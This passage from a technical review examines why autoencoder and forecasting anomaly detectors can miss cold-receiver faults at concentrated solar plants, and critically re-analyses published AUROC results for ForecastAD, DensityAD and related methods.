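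Bouman and Heskes recommend that users run a similar search on their own detectors, using an optimisation method when the bottleneck is too large for a grid search. This is sensible, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the detector is sound.

*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025), from one of the large detector experiments at CERN, describes a special case of this problem called complexity bias, in which outliers are simpler than the training data and therefore easy to reconstruct. An evenly cold receiver is arguably a simpler image than a hot one with a temperature gradient, and a constant signal is simpler still. Such faults could have lower reconstruction errors than healthy data.

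### Squared error and improbable values

Even a forecaster that has learned everything it can from the normal data may give a fault a low score. Suppose that the receiver is normally at either 300 or 550 °C, depending on something the model's inputs don't reveal, such as whether the operators have just turned the heliostats away. It is never at 425 °C. If the model forecasts 550, the scores are:

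- for an impossible 425: (425 − 550)² = 15,625
- for a normal 300: (300 − 550)² = 62,500

Any threshold that catches the fault also raises a false alarm every time the receiver is at 300 °C.

Training to minimise squared error worsens this problem because it favours forecasting the mean. If the two normal temperatures, 300 and 550, are equally common, always forecasting 550 gives an average squared error of 31,250 on normal data. Always forecasting the mean, 425, halves this to 15,625, the lowest average of any fixed forecast. The best fixed forecast by the usual training measure is therefore a temperature that never occurs in normal data. A faulty reading of 425 then scores 0, while every normal reading scores 15,625, so the AUROC for this fault is 0%.

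Detectors based on reconstruction error assume that a value becomes less likely the further it is from the prediction. Moore and Morelli (2024), in *conDENSE*, use a distribution with two peaks to show that this assumption is false between the peaks. Estievenart and colleagues apply the argument to solar receivers and show anomalous thermal images that a model reconstructs well, although similar images are rare in the data. The Mahalanobis distance does not solve this problem, because it also measures the distance from a single predicted point.

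An autoencoder trained on the two-state receiver can interpolate between the two states. A one-number bottleneck that can encode 300 and 550 can usually encode 425 as well, so the model may copy this impossible value.

In principle, a likelihood score avoids this problem. If the temperature varies around each of its two normal values with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, 425 is 25 standard deviations from both, and its probability density is practically zero. However, the CMS Collaboration notes that normalizing flows, likelihood models that calculate a density by transforming the data step by step into a simple distribution, can assign high likelihood to outliers, and that nobody has a general solution. Moore and Morelli cite a comparison in which deep density models tended to do worse than reconstruction models.

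*Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space* (Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga, 2026) points out that the likelihood of an observation measures how common it is, not whether it fits the way the system develops over time. Cold receivers are common, so a model of *p*(*x*) will accept one even at noon. The operator needs *p*(*x* | *t*), the density given the time or the preceding measurements.

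Squared error can also work if the model has better inputs. If the inputs include where the heliostats are pointing, the model can forecast 300 or 550 as appropriate, and a value of 425 is then far from either forecast.

### When reconstruction can succeed

In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (September 2026) set out what an autoencoder would have to reproduce for its error to be a good anomaly score. They assume that normal data fall into several groups, each on its own smooth surface, and treat each surface as flat over short distances. A model's range is the set of everything it can output.

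In a hypothetical receiver with two panels, each measurement gives the panels' deviations from their usual temperatures. The weather sometimes changes the left panel's temperature and sometimes the right's, but never both at once. Then (−40, 0) and (0, −40) are normal, while their sum, (−40, −40), is a fault in which the whole receiver is cold. A linear model's output for a sum of inputs is the sum of its outputs for each input, so if it reconstructs both normal measurements exactly, it also reconstructs the fault exactly.

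The analysis's term for this is *join blindness*. The join is the smallest flat space that contains all the normal groups, which here is the whole plane. Any linear model that can reproduce all the groups can also reproduce every point in the join. Only a nonlinear model can reproduce the two lines of normal data without also reproducing the rest of the plane.

Restricting the model causes the opposite problem, false alarms on normal data. With a bottleneck of one number, a linear model can follow the left panel or the right one, but not both. If it follows the left, it reconstructs the normal measurement (0, −40) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 1,600.

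When groups do have patterns in common, a small model tends to keep those and lose the patterns specific to one group, which Yamaç and colleagues call *meet preference*. They prove it for linear autoencoders under simplified conditions. Let there be *M* equally common groups, with variance σ²(shared) along each shared direction and σ²(own) along each direction that belongs to one group. A pattern that appears in only one group counts for only 1/*M* of the data, so the model keeps the shared directions first whenever

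σ²(shared) > σ²(own)/*M*

This condition holds more easily when a plant has more normal states. Patterns that occur only while a receiver warms up would be among the first to be dropped, and healthy start-up images would then get high errors.

The best possible range contains only the normal surfaces. A model that reproduces all normal data must have these surfaces in its range, and adding anything else can only bring the range closer to a fault. This result concerns the distance between a measurement and the range, which equals the reconstruction error only if the network always outputs the nearest point in its range. An ordinary autoencoder does not necessarily do this. Its error may be larger than the distance, so it might catch a fault that the distance alone would miss, or give a normal measurement too large an error.

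A fault that lies on a surface of normal data has distance 0 from even the best possible range, so the ideal model would still need context to detect a cold receiver at noon.

On toy data with two normal groups, the results matched the theory. A linear autoencoder with a two-number bottleneck had an AUROC of 46%, since it reconstructed faults as well as it did normal points. A ReLU network with the same bottleneck had an AUROC of 100%. A linear autoencoder with a one-number bottleneck had an AUROC of 42%, and its average error on normal test data was almost ten times that of the larger linear model.

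To get closer to the ideal range without examples of faults, Yamaç and colleagues propose a training method called Push and Pull. It adds a disturbance to a normal sample *x* to make *x*′, passes *x*′ through the network to get the output *x̂*, and adds this term to the ordinary loss:

*d*(*x̂*, *x*) + max(0, α*d*(*x*′, *x*) − *d*(*x̂*, *x*′))

Here *d* is a distance. The first part pulls the output towards the clean sample. The second part pushes the output away from the disturbed sample until the distance between them is at least α times the size of the disturbance. In the example with two panels, disturbing (−40, 0) by (0, −40) produces the fault (−40, −40). With α = 1, a network that copies the fault has a loss of 40 from each part, 80 in total, while a network that restores (−40, 0) has a loss of 0.

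The guarantee covers only the kinds of disturbance used in training. It also may not hold when the network lacks context such as the time of day. Cooling a normal noon image evenly produces an image similar to a normal morning one. Push and Pull would train the network to turn that image back into one of a hot receiver, while the ordinary loss trains the same network to leave morning images unchanged.

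An optional second stage freezes the trained autoencoder and trains another one in the same way on its compressed values. The team tested the variants on MNIST with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits and all others as anomalies:

| Autoencoder | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Two-number bottleneck, as used by Bouman and Heskes | 86.6% |
| Nine-number bottleneck | 89.3% |
| Nine numbers, hiding parts of the input (masking) | 88.1% |
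| Nine numbers, penalty for using many of them at once (sparsity) | 89.0% |
| Nine numbers, removing added disturbances (denoising) | 89.5% |
| Nine numbers, Push and Pull | 89.7% |
| Push and Pull with a second stage | 90.9% |
| Push and Pull with a second stage and sparsity | 92.8% |
| Push and Pull with a second stage, sparsity and masking | 92.9% |

Push and Pull alone adds little here. Most of the gain comes from the second stage, which helped with the digit 1, a simple shape that the first stage reconstructed well. Together, the two stages missed 87% of the nines, presumably because a handwritten 9 can look like a 4 or a 7. In another test, where 1 was one of the normal digits, the second stage made almost no difference.

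The gains on degraded photographs were far larger. Averaged over 16 sets with noise, blur, rain or underwater haze, the AUROC was 50% for an ordinary autoencoder, 93% for Push and Pull and 94% for the two-stage version. Training included artificial blur and noise but no rain or underwater haze. Part of the gain may be due to the choice of normal images, because the rain and underwater tests took theirs from a separate collection with finer detail.

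The cleanest comparison used sharp and blurred versions of the same video frames. Push and Pull raised the AUROC from 57% to almost 100% at the strongest blur, but lowered it from 73% to 61% at the weakest. It also rebuilt the sharp frames much less accurately than the ordinary autoencoder. The larger error on normal frames need not cause more false alarms if engineers set the threshold using the new model's scores, but it can hide slight faults.

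The improvement was modest on more conventional benchmarks. For small colour photographs, AUROC rose from 69.0% with the ordinary autoencoder to 71.7% with both stages. The experiments also used validation data containing anomalies to decide when to stop training and how strong to make the push. A plant with no labelled faults could not do that, so its results would probably be somewhat worse.

### Smaller bottlenecks and other restrictions

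Narrowing the bottleneck to stop the model from rebuilding too much does not work in the example with two tubes. The bottleneck is already a single number, so narrowing it further leaves a model that always outputs the average, which is (425, 425) if the normal temperatures are evenly spread. The cold pair (320, 320) now gets an error of 22,050, but a healthy (550, 550) gets 31,250. A threshold just low enough to catch the fault would flag everything below 320 and above 530 °C, or 16% of the normal data. A working receiver spends much of its day near the top of its range, so the real share would be higher.

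The MNIST results don't favour a narrow bottleneck either. Some errors were misleadingly low even when the bottleneck held only two numbers, and widening it to nine raised the AUROC. A bottleneck that is too narrow can lose normal detail and still reconstruct the faults that matter.

Another option is to monitor the compressed values as well as the error. This detects (250, 250), whose compressed value is outside the normal range, but not (320, 320), whose compressed value is within it. Bouman and Heskes are sceptical of relying on distances or densities in the compressed space, because some anomalies land close to normal data there.

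Regularisation, which means adding a restriction or penalty during training, has had mixed results. In the MNIST table, masking and sparsity on their own slightly lowered the AUROC, and denoising raised it by only 0.2 points. A variational autoencoder, which keeps the compressed values close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, did much worse on the blurred video frames. Yamaç and colleagues used a large pretrained one without retraining it, and it rebuilt the most blurred frames with roughly a ninth of the squared error it made on sharp ones. This strong complexity bias gave it an AUROC of 3%.

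The normalized autoencoder tackles the cause more directly. It treats the reconstruction error *E*(*x*) as defining a probability distribution, *p*(*x*) = exp(−*E*(*x*))/Ω, where Ω makes the total probability 1. Training then minimises

average *E* over normal data − average *E* over samples drawn from *p*

The samples come from regions where the model currently has a low error. Training raises the error there unless normal data in the same region lower it again. A point such as (250, 250) would eventually be sampled and lose its low score, while (320, 320) would keep its low score because it is part of the normal data.

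Drawing the samples takes many small random steps, and there is time for only a limited number, so the samples follow *p* only approximately. The CMS Collaboration found the original method unstable and replaced its loss with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. In simulations of particle collisions, the new version trained stably and recognised a wide range of unusual particle jets without needing examples of them for training. An ordinary autoencoder had failed on these jets because it rebuilt them too well.

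### A memory of normal examples

A different approach is to stop the decoder from using the compressed input at all. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, built an autoencoder with a memory of *N* typical normal patterns *m*₁, …, *m*_N, which training adjusts along with the rest of the network. The encoder's output *z* serves only to look up similar patterns, and the decoder receives a weighted mixture of them:

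*ẑ* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ

The weights are positive, add up to 1 and are largest for the patterns most similar to *z*. A network trained on the digit 5 reconstructs an image of a 9 as a 5, so the error is large.

A simplified memory for the two tubes shows the trade-off. It stores three whole measurements, (300, 300), (425, 425) and (550, 550), and replaces each input with the nearest one. The faulty pair (250, 250) becomes (300, 300), with an error of 5,000, so the memory no longer extrapolates to the fault. But a healthy (362, 362) also becomes (300, 300), with an error of 7,688. A threshold just below 5,000 would catch the fault but raise false alarms on a fifth of the normal data, if these are evenly spread.

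Mixing the stored measurements removes those false alarms. With the right weights, the memory can rebuild every normal pair exactly, while (250, 250) still scores 5,000 because no mixture with positive weights can produce a value below 300. But mixing also allows interpolation again. If the only normal temperatures are 300 and 550 °C, equal parts of both give an impossible 425 °C. Because a complicated mixture may still rebuild an anomaly, Gong and colleagues set small weights to zero and add a penalty that favours mixtures of few patterns.

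The measured benefit is small. Averaged over ten tests each, the AUROC rose from 96.2% to 97.5% on MNIST and from 57.1% to 60.9% on small photographs. On three sets of surveillance video, it rose by 1.5 to 2.4 points. On the hardest of these three, an autoencoder with the memory but without the restrictions on mixing did slightly worse than an ordinary autoencoder.

The memory's effect on false alarms is less clear. Bouman and Heskes state that the memory severely reduces the network's ability to reconstruct and makes training more complicated. *Improving unsupervised anomaly localization by applying multi-scale memories to autoencoders* (2020) likewise reports that a limited set of stored patterns sometimes fails to restore normal parts of an image. Neither paper gives a false-alarm rate for this problem. On computer-network records, Gong and colleagues found that the memory raised both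 precision and recall from about 93% to between 96% and 97%, so it may add false alarms but does not always do so.

A memory trained on whole days of receiver images will contain cold mornings. When the receiver is cold at noon, the lookup returns a pattern from one of those mornings and the error is small. Engineers could store the time of day with each pattern and search only patterns from the same hour. The lookup would then match (320, 320) at noon with a pattern near 540 °C and produce a large error. On a cloudy day, the same rule would raise false alarms unless the memory held enough patterns from cloudy noons.

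## The labelled experiment on low-temperature faults at a solar plant

The arithmetic with two tubes proves that a detector can miss a cold receiver at noon, but it doesn't show how closely such faults resemble healthy mornings at a real plant. The best evidence on that comes from a research group at the University of Mons in Belgium, which used infrared images of an operating receiver. The group ran a small trial in 2023, and Patra and colleagues followed it with a larger experiment in 2024.

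### A first trial with 1,312 labelled images

In *Anomaly detection in irregular image sequences for concentrated solar power plants* (2023), Patra, Le and Ben Taieb trained several detectors on 29,186 images from two months of operation. They did not check these images for faults, so the training data was unlabelled and not strictly normal-only. For the test, they drew 1,312 images at random from the other ten months and labelled them by hand with help from plant experts.

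An ordinary autoencoder had an AUROC of 3%, so faults almost always had lower reconstruction errors than normal images. Reversing the score would have produced an excellent detector for this test set, but nobody could have known that from the training images alone. Complexity bias probably explains part of the result, since an image of an evenly cold receiver is easy to reconstruct. The seasons may explain another part, because healthy images from the other ten months could have differed from the training images.

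The team then trained a separate autoencoder for each hour of the day. The average AUROC was 53%, with a standard deviation of 24 points between hours, a large spread that the team attributes to some hours having few training images. The 53% is not directly comparable with the 3%, because each hourly model only has to rank images from its own hour. Training by hour removes much of the confusion between morning and noon, but the detectors were still close to chance on average. Two versions of deep SVDD, the boundary method, did no better, with AUROCs between 41% and 51% whether the team trained them by hour or not.

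A forecasting model reached 84% to 86%. It predicted each image from the previous 30 and the time gaps between them. It then averaged the error over all pixels and measured how unusual that average was compared with the errors in training. As printed, the formula averages signed errors, so pixels that are too hot can cancel pixels that are too cold. A narrow hot streak would also have little effect on an average over 111,872 pixels. The 2024 model squares the error at each pixel instead.

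### How the images got their labels

For the larger experiment, the team labelled 16,917 images from a year of operation. All came from the power phase, when the receiver spends longest at high temperatures. Before labelling, they removed days with very few images and days on which the receiver stayed cold throughout the middle segment, which they thought probably reflected sensor or system failures.

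Images in the start segment were labelled normal if the temperature rose consistently and by more than 5 °C, and images in the end segment if it fell by more than 5 °C. Images with the opposite trend were labelled as anomalies.

For the middle segment, where the temperature should be stable, the team used four rules:

1. *Change since the previous image.* Square the difference between the two images at each pixel and take the 95th percentile of these squares. The image is anomalous if this value is in the top 0.1% for the whole dataset.
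2. *Difference from the day's average.* Subtract the day's mean temperature from the image's mean temperature. The coldest 1% of images by this measure are anomalous.
3. *Difference from the day's first images.* Take the first five images of the middle segment as templates and compare each later image with them. By the team's account, the first two rules find only low-temperature faults, and this one also finds high-temperature faults.
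4. *Freezing.* Look for sharp edges within the image. One score is the largest difference between neighbouring rows of pixels. The other measures vertical edges with a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector. If either score exceeds a fixed threshold, the image is anomalous.

The fourth rule suits the hot streak of a blocked tube, which has a vertical edge on each side. It also detects cold patches with sharp borders.

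The rules produced only a first set of labels. The team then grouped similar images, inspected the centre of each group, checked each image with plant experts and corrected the labels. This review matters because the second rule marks 1% of images as anomalous regardless of how many faults the plant had.

The procedure favours short faults, although long ones are the difficult case for a forecaster. A receiver that goes cold for twenty minutes stands out from the day's average. One that stays cold from morning to evening lowers the average itself, and the team has already removed such days from the data.

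### ForecastAD step by step

The team's forecaster, ForecastAD, predicts each image from the previous 30 images and their times, and uses the squared error as the anomaly score. The team first trains the encoder and decoder as an ordinary autoencoder to rebuild normal images. It then puts a four-layer LSTM between them and trains all three parts together to forecast the next image.

Each compressed image *z* has two associated times, the gap τ since the previous image and the time δ since the day's operation began. A set of sine waves turns each time into a vector of 16 numbers, ψ(τ) and ψ(δ). The method adds the two vectors and appends the sum to *z*, so the LSTM's input is [*z*, ψ(τ) + ψ(δ)]. The decoder receives the times of the image it predicts, encoded in the same way.

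The forecast accounts for the gap τ since the last image because the camera takes images at irregular intervals. During warm-up, a receiver changes far more in five minutes than in one.

### Training with and without cold images

The team trained every detector on normal images twice, once using only the middle segment and once using all three segments. They tested each version on middle images, on start and end images, and on all of them together. The comparison included seven detectors that process one image at a time, among them the autoencoder and PatchCore. PatchCore stores features of normal images and scores a new image by how far its features are from the stored ones.

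Patra and colleagues report these AUROCs, averaged over five training runs:

| Trained on | Detector | Middle | Start and end | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle only | Autoencoder | 98.05% | 46.43% | 87.87% |
| Middle only | PatchCore | 99.23% | 50.58% | 89.04% |
| Middle only | ForecastAD | 99.86% | 46.22% | 89.89% |
| All segments | Autoencoder | 96.67% | 45.92% | 85.45% |
| All segments | PatchCore | 96.78% | 60.15% | 91.38% |
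| All segments | ForecastAD | 94.78% | 85.81% | 92.53% |

ForecastAD scored 85.81% on start and end images, about 26 points ahead of PatchCore, the best of the other detectors. It scored only 46.22% when the team trained it on the middle segment alone, even though it still had the earlier images and the time as inputs. Without training examples of a receiver warming up, it presumably forecasts a hot receiver at that hour and makes large errors on healthy and faulty images alike. A detector therefore needs both the context as an input and normal training examples from that context.

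The paper's appendix reports accuracies and F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall), which imply that there were 2,152 test images, exactly half of them anomalous. The middle segment had 1,049 anomalies among 1,803 images, but the start and end segments together had only 27 among 349. With so few anomalies, a standard formula gives the 85.81% a margin of error of about 9 points either way. ForecastAD's lead over PatchCore is too large to be explained by this error, unless the 27 images come from just two or three incidents. Images taken minutes apart during the same incident are hardly independent, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents.

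The appendix also includes a detector that ignores the image and uses the time of day as the anomaly score, so later images count as more anomalous. Its AUROC on the middle segment was 87%, so faults in the test set must cluster late in that segment. The third rule may have contributed, since it compares every image with the first five and a healthy receiver can drift over the day. A few long afternoon faults could have had the same effect, because at one to five minutes per image the 1,049 anomalies cover only 17 to 87 hours. Since time of day alone reaches 87%, an AUROC in the nineties on the middle segment is less impressive than it looks.

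When the team used the time of day as an alarm, it detected none of the 27 faults in the start and end segments but flagged 107 normal images there. The flagged images were the late ones, so all 27 faults were probably in the start segment. ForecastAD's best result therefore seems to come from detecting warm-ups that stalled or reversed. It doesn't directly show that the model can detect a cold receiver at noon, which would appear in the middle images.

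### Why cold normal images lowered the scores on hot ones

All eight detectors did worse on the middle segment after training on all segments. FastFlow, which estimates how probable an image's features are, fell from 99.83% to 92.38%, and ForecastAD lost about 5 points. The autoencoder's 1.4-point drop is small enough to be noise.

Patra and colleagues attribute this to the small number of cold normal images. They think the models had too few to learn from, and that those few acted as contamination, making it harder to learn what normal operation looks like. The same result could also occur if the models learned well. A model trained only on hot receivers gives every cold one a high anomaly score, including a cold receiver at noon. Once the training set includes cold mornings, the model reconstructs cold images better and gives the noon fault a lower score. The contextual problem would produce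 this trade-off. The published results do not separate the two explanations, and both could be true.

The middle test set doesn't show the contextual problem, because there a detector only has to tell cold faults from hot normal images. The difficulty arises when it has to rank a fault from the middle of the day against a healthy image from the morning or evening. The paper doesn't report that comparison, but it can be worked out from the reported figures. An AUROC is the share of fault-normal pairs that a detector ranks correctly. Of the 1.16 million pairs in the full test set, about 791,000 lie within the middle segment and 9,000 within the start and end segments. The other 358,000 mix the two groups, and 94% of those pair a fault from the middle with a normal image from the start or end. Subtracting the correctly ranked pairs within each group from the correctly ranked pairs in the full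 set gives the number of mixed pairs ranked correctly.

After training on all segments, the detectors ranked these mixed pairs correctly at the following rates:

| Detector | Correct mixed pairs |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 62% |
| PatchCore | 80% |
| PaDiM, which models the usual features at each image position | 85% |
| FastFlow | 85% |
| ForecastAD | 88% |

ForecastAD still scores highest on the test closest to the case of a cold receiver at noon, but its lead is no larger than the variation between training runs. Two detectors that use neither the time nor an earlier image score almost as well, so most of the real faults must look different from healthy mornings. Some are hot streaks, and others may be cold only in places. The plain autoencoder does much worse, which suggests that reconstruction error itself is part of the problem.

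Cold training images helped some detectors. On the same mixed pairs, PatchCore scored 67% and ForecastAD 69% when trained on the middle segment alone, so both gained much more here from the cold images than they lost on the hot images. The autoencoder fell from 66% to 62%.

### An AUROC of 86% and many false alarms

On start and end images, ForecastAD's AUPR was 28.73%. That is almost four times the chance level of about 7.7%, the share of faults among those 349 images. It is still a poor result for a control room, because an AUROC of 86% means that, on average, 14% of the normal images score higher than a given fault. That is about 46 of the 322 normal images, more than the 27 faults in the set.

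The effect is easier to see at a fixed threshold. The team chose each detector's threshold to give the best F1 score on validation data. From the published figures, the results for training on all segments were approximately:

| Detector | Middle: faults caught (of 1,049) | Middle: false alarms (of 754) | Start and end: faults caught (of 27) | Start and end: false alarms (of 322) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
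| Autoencoder | 1,003 | 78 | 21 | 252 |
| PatchCore | 947 | 66 | 17 | 144 |
| ForecastAD | 910 | 63 | 22 | 77 |

In the start and end segments, the autoencoder flagged 78% of the faults and 78% of the normal images, which is what one would expect from a detector that can't distinguish them. ForecastAD caught about as many faults with less than a third of the false alarms, although more than three-quarters of its alarms there were still false.

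In the middle segment, however, the autoencoder did better. It missed 46 faults while ForecastAD missed 139, with similar numbers of false alarms. An operator who cares mainly about faults at full power, and can ignore alarms during warm-up and cool-down, might reasonably prefer the autoencoder.

Plant operators would not want to copy these thresholds. On a day with 270 normal middle images and 30 normal start and end images, ForecastAD would raise about 30 false alarms. The threshold that gives the best F1 score depends on how common faults are in the validation data. If they were as common there as in the test data, the false alarms from a low threshold would have reduced the F1 score only a little. Operators of a plant where faults are rare would set the threshold higher and miss more faults. Choosing a threshold by F1 score also requires labelled faults, which operators who rely on normal-only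 training may not have.

The AUPR of 92.97% for all test images has the same weakness, since half of those images were faults.

### What the earlier images and the times contribute

To find out which inputs matter, the team retrained ForecastAD without some of them. The table gives AUROCs after training on all segments, with one standard error over five runs:

| Inputs | Start and end | All |
|---|---|---|
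| Earlier images only | 72.9 ± 7.2% | 92.7 ± 1.3% |
| Earlier images and time since the previous one | 84.1 ± 3.8% | 92.5 ± 0.8% |
| Earlier images and time since the start of operation | 82.7 ± 3.1% | 91.1 ± 1.1% |
| Earlier images and both times | 85.8 ± 1.2% | 92.5 ± 0.8% |

Most of the forecaster's advantage over the autoencoder on start and end images comes from the earlier images. It was 27 points ahead without any time input, and adding either time brought roughly another 10 points. Patra and colleagues conclude that both times are needed for reliable detection, but the gain from the second is smaller than the standard errors. Over all images, the times made no difference.

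This result is somewhat surprising, because in theory the time since the start of operation helps the model detect a receiver that has been cold for hours. But the team had removed the days on which the receiver stayed cold throughout, so this input had little chance to help. The time since the last image is more useful for the remaining faults because it indicates how much the temperature should have changed. Estievenart and colleagues later kept only the time since the last image in their model.

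The number of earlier images had no clear effect on the AUROC for the start and end segments, which was 78% with one earlier image, 88% with five, 78% with ten and 86% with thirty. On the full test set, the score rose from 84% with one earlier image to 93% with thirty and then levelled off. The 2023 trial had found that longer sequences improved results considerably, but these scores support that finding only for the full test set. Skipping the first step, in which the autoencoder learns to rebuild images, reduced the start-and-end score to 75%.

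The team chose the size of the LSTM by its scores on the test sets, and apparently the sequence length too. Of the eight lengths they tried, thirty images gave the best AUROC across all images. But six of the seven single-image detectors came from a standard software library and used the settings their developers recommend. This tuning could explain part of ForecastAD's small lead across all images, but hardly its 26-point lead on start and end images. ForecastAD fell behind in the group's 2025 tests on two plants. At plant A it scored 86%, against 90% for an autoencoder that takes a sequence of images and 94% for DensityAD, which uses a likelihood score.

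### Labels that suit a forecaster

The labels give a forecaster an advantage. In the start and end segments, an image is anomalous because the temperature is moving the wrong way. A single image doesn't show which way the temperature is moving, so the other detectors could succeed only if a faulty warm-up also looked different from a healthy one. The first rule for the middle segment also favours forecasters. It labels an image anomalous when the change since the last image is very large, and this change is equal to the error of a forecaster that simply repeats the last image.

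The result still matters, because a receiver that cools while it should be warming up is a real problem, and an operator would use the trend to spot it. But the experiment can't show how much of ForecastAD's success requires a neural network, because none of the simple detectors in the appendix used the change since the previous image, which would have been the natural comparison. They used the time of day and the mean, maximum and spread of the temperature.

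Patra's later doctoral thesis, *Deep Visual Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination and Anomaly Heterogeneity*, comes closer to that test. It turns the first two labelling rules into an anomaly score and applies it to simulated images of the plant. This score had an AUROC of 69%, compared with 95% for ForecastAD on the same data. If the labels merely repeated those two rules, the rule-based score's AUROC should have been close to 100%. This counts against the worry that ForecastAD only rediscovered the labelling rules, although simulated images may not reproduce the changes between real ones very faithfully.

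### Higher scores on simulated images

The plant's images are confidential, so Patra and colleagues released a simulated dataset. They trained a variational autoencoder on the real images and used it to generate new ones for a given time of day, segment and class (normal, anomalous or unlabelled). An LSTM supplied information about the sequence.

ForecastAD's AUROC on the start and end segments rose from 86% to 99% on these images, and its AUPR rose from 29% to 88%. PatchCore and the autoencoder both reached 66% there. The detectors rank in a similar order on the real data, which gives some support to the main finding, but the simulation is an easier test for a forecaster. The generator produces each image from the time and the class, so the time probably predicts a healthy image better than it does at a real plant with passing clouds. Variational autoencoders also tend to smooth away fine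 detail. The simulated dataset is useful for checking the code, but a high score on it is weak evidence of how many false alarms a plant would get.

The thesis also used the simulated data to compare training on "normal data" in its two senses. ForecastAD's AUROC was 94.9% with clean training images and 90.5% when 10% of the training images were anomalous. Training on unlabelled data therefore reduced performance here, but only moderately at this level of contamination. Patra then combined the contaminated model's score with the score from the first two labelling rules, without retraining the model, and the AUROC rose to 93.5%. The rules were a weak detector by themselves, but they evidently contained information that the contaminated model lacked.

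### Freezing, and the phases left out

The experiment provides less evidence about freezing than about cold receivers. Patra and colleagues do not report how many anomalies each rule produced or separate scores for each kind of fault. The only clue to the mix of faults is the result for another simple detector, which treats colder images as more anomalous. Its AUROC on the middle segment was 82%, so most of the faults there were probably low-temperature faults. A narrow hot streak would barely change an image's average temperature, and a hot receiver would lower this detector's score.

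Nothing in the results suggests that hot streaks are hard to detect. All the detectors in the main comparison scored at least 94% on the middle segment after training on it, and ForecastAD's error maps highlight the streaks in the examples shown, though these are only a few chosen images. The freezing rule also needs an edge strong enough to pass its threshold. An image with a faint streak that neither the rule nor the experts caught would be labelled normal, and the test would count a detector's correct flag as a false alarm.

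The 2024 experiment covered only the power phase, so it also left out preheating and filling, when a frozen plug still shows up as a cold patch and operators could catch it before the mirrors deliver full power. A detector for those phases would have to learn what normal preheating looks like, including the uneven warming that Reisch and colleagues saw in Jülich.

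## Experiments that score images by likelihood instead of error

ForecastAD predicts a single image and measures how far the real image is from that prediction. The Mons group's next detector, DensityAD, uses similar context to estimate how probable the real image is. Estievenart and colleagues tested it on 16,343 images from one working plant (A) and 15,181 from another (B).

They made the change because of the two-peak argument, in which a value that never occurs can lie closer to the forecast than a normal one. As expected from this argument, their examples of well-reconstructed anomalous images had a low estimated density. But a few chosen examples can't show how common such images are, or how many faults have a large error and a high density instead.

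### How a flow calculates a likelihood

DensityAD is a conditional normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns an image *x* into an equally long list of numbers *z* and can turn *z* back into exactly the same image. It therefore rebuilds every image perfectly, including faulty ones, and its reconstruction error is useless as a score. Training adjusts the network until the *z* values of the training images look like draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of an image then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

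log *p*(*x*) = log *p*_z(*z*) + log |det(∂*z*/∂*x*)|

The first term is highest when *z* is at the centre of the bell curve. The second measures how much the network stretches the space around *x*. The network stretches regions full of training images so that they fill most of the bell curve, and squeezes empty regions to almost nothing.

The two-state receiver from the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees around 300 and 550 °C, shows why both terms matter. An ideal flow for this receiver gives:

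| Temperature | *z* | First term | Second term | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 °C | −0.67 | −1.1 | −2.1 | 3.2 |
| 425 °C | 0 | −0.9 | −314.1 | 315.0 |
| 550 °C | 0.67 | −1.1 | −2.1 | 3.2 |

Half of normal temperatures lie below 425 and half above, so the flow maps 425 to the centre of the bell curve. By the first term alone, this impossible temperature would be the most normal of the three. The second term corrects this because the flow compresses the empty gap between the two states to almost zero width. Real networks can't compress the gap that much and tend to leave a small amount of probability between separate clusters, so a trained flow would give 425 a less extreme score.

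DensityAD's score is the negative log-likelihood of the new image given its context *c*:

*s*(*x*, *c*) = −log *p*(*x* | *c*)

DensityAD computes *c* from the previous 30 images and the time gaps between them, much as ForecastAD does. The flow is a conditional version of Glow, a widely used flow for images. It works on images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 values.

The team also tried a simpler score, the distance of *z* from the origin. For each score, they plotted the distributions for normal and anomalous test images from plant A and measured their overlap. The overlap was 64% for the distance, 26% for ForecastAD's squared error and 22% for the negative log-likelihood. At any threshold, the false-alarm rate and the missed-fault rate add up to at least the overlap. An operator who accepts false alarms on 10% of normal images would therefore miss at least 12% of the faults with the likelihood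 score and at least 16% with the squared error.

The distance probably fails for the same reason as in the example, where it would give 425 °C the lowest score. The team's expectation that normal images would cluster near the origin is also doubtful with so many pixels, because in 4,096 dimensions nearly all samples from a standard normal distribution lie about 64 units from the origin.

### AUROC at two plants

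The comparison included two detectors that look at single images. CFlow applies a flow to features from a pretrained image network, and DRÆM learns from artificial defects added to normal images. Three others use earlier images and score by error: ForecastAD, an autoencoder for image sequences (the spatiotemporal autoencoder), and TimeSformer, a video model that the team fitted with ForecastAD's decoder. The AUROCs, with one standard error over three training runs, were:

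| Detector | Type of score | Uses earlier images | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFlow | Likelihood | No | 76.46 ± 0.92% | 55.80 ± 5.47% |
| DRÆM | Defect detection | No | 81.55 ± 1.90% | 78.82 ± 5.72% |
| ForecastAD | Error | Yes | 86.28 ± 1.74% | 81.76 ± 0.70% |
| TimeSformer | Error | Yes | 87.80 ± 2.46% | 88.59 ± 2.14% |
| Spatiotemporal autoencoder | Error | Yes | 89.47 ± 1.59% | 89.90 ± 1.18% |
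| DensityAD | Likelihood | Yes | 94.25 ± 0.20% | 91.93 ± 0.52% |

DensityAD came first at both plants, but the other likelihood method, CFlow, came last at both. The use of earlier images predicts a detector's rank better than the type of score does, since all four detectors that use them beat both that don't.

At plant B, DensityAD's lead over the spatiotemporal autoencoder is only 2 points, about one and a half times the combined standard error, so it could be due to chance. In an earlier version of the paper, Estievenart and colleagues reported 89.81% for this autoencoder at plant A and 84.2% at plant B, which gave DensityAD a lead of almost 8 points at B. Between the two versions, CFlow's result at plant B fell from 73.97% to 55.8%, while the figures for ForecastAD and DensityAD stayed the same. The results of the competing methods evidently vary by more than DensityAD's lead, depending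 on how the team sets them up.

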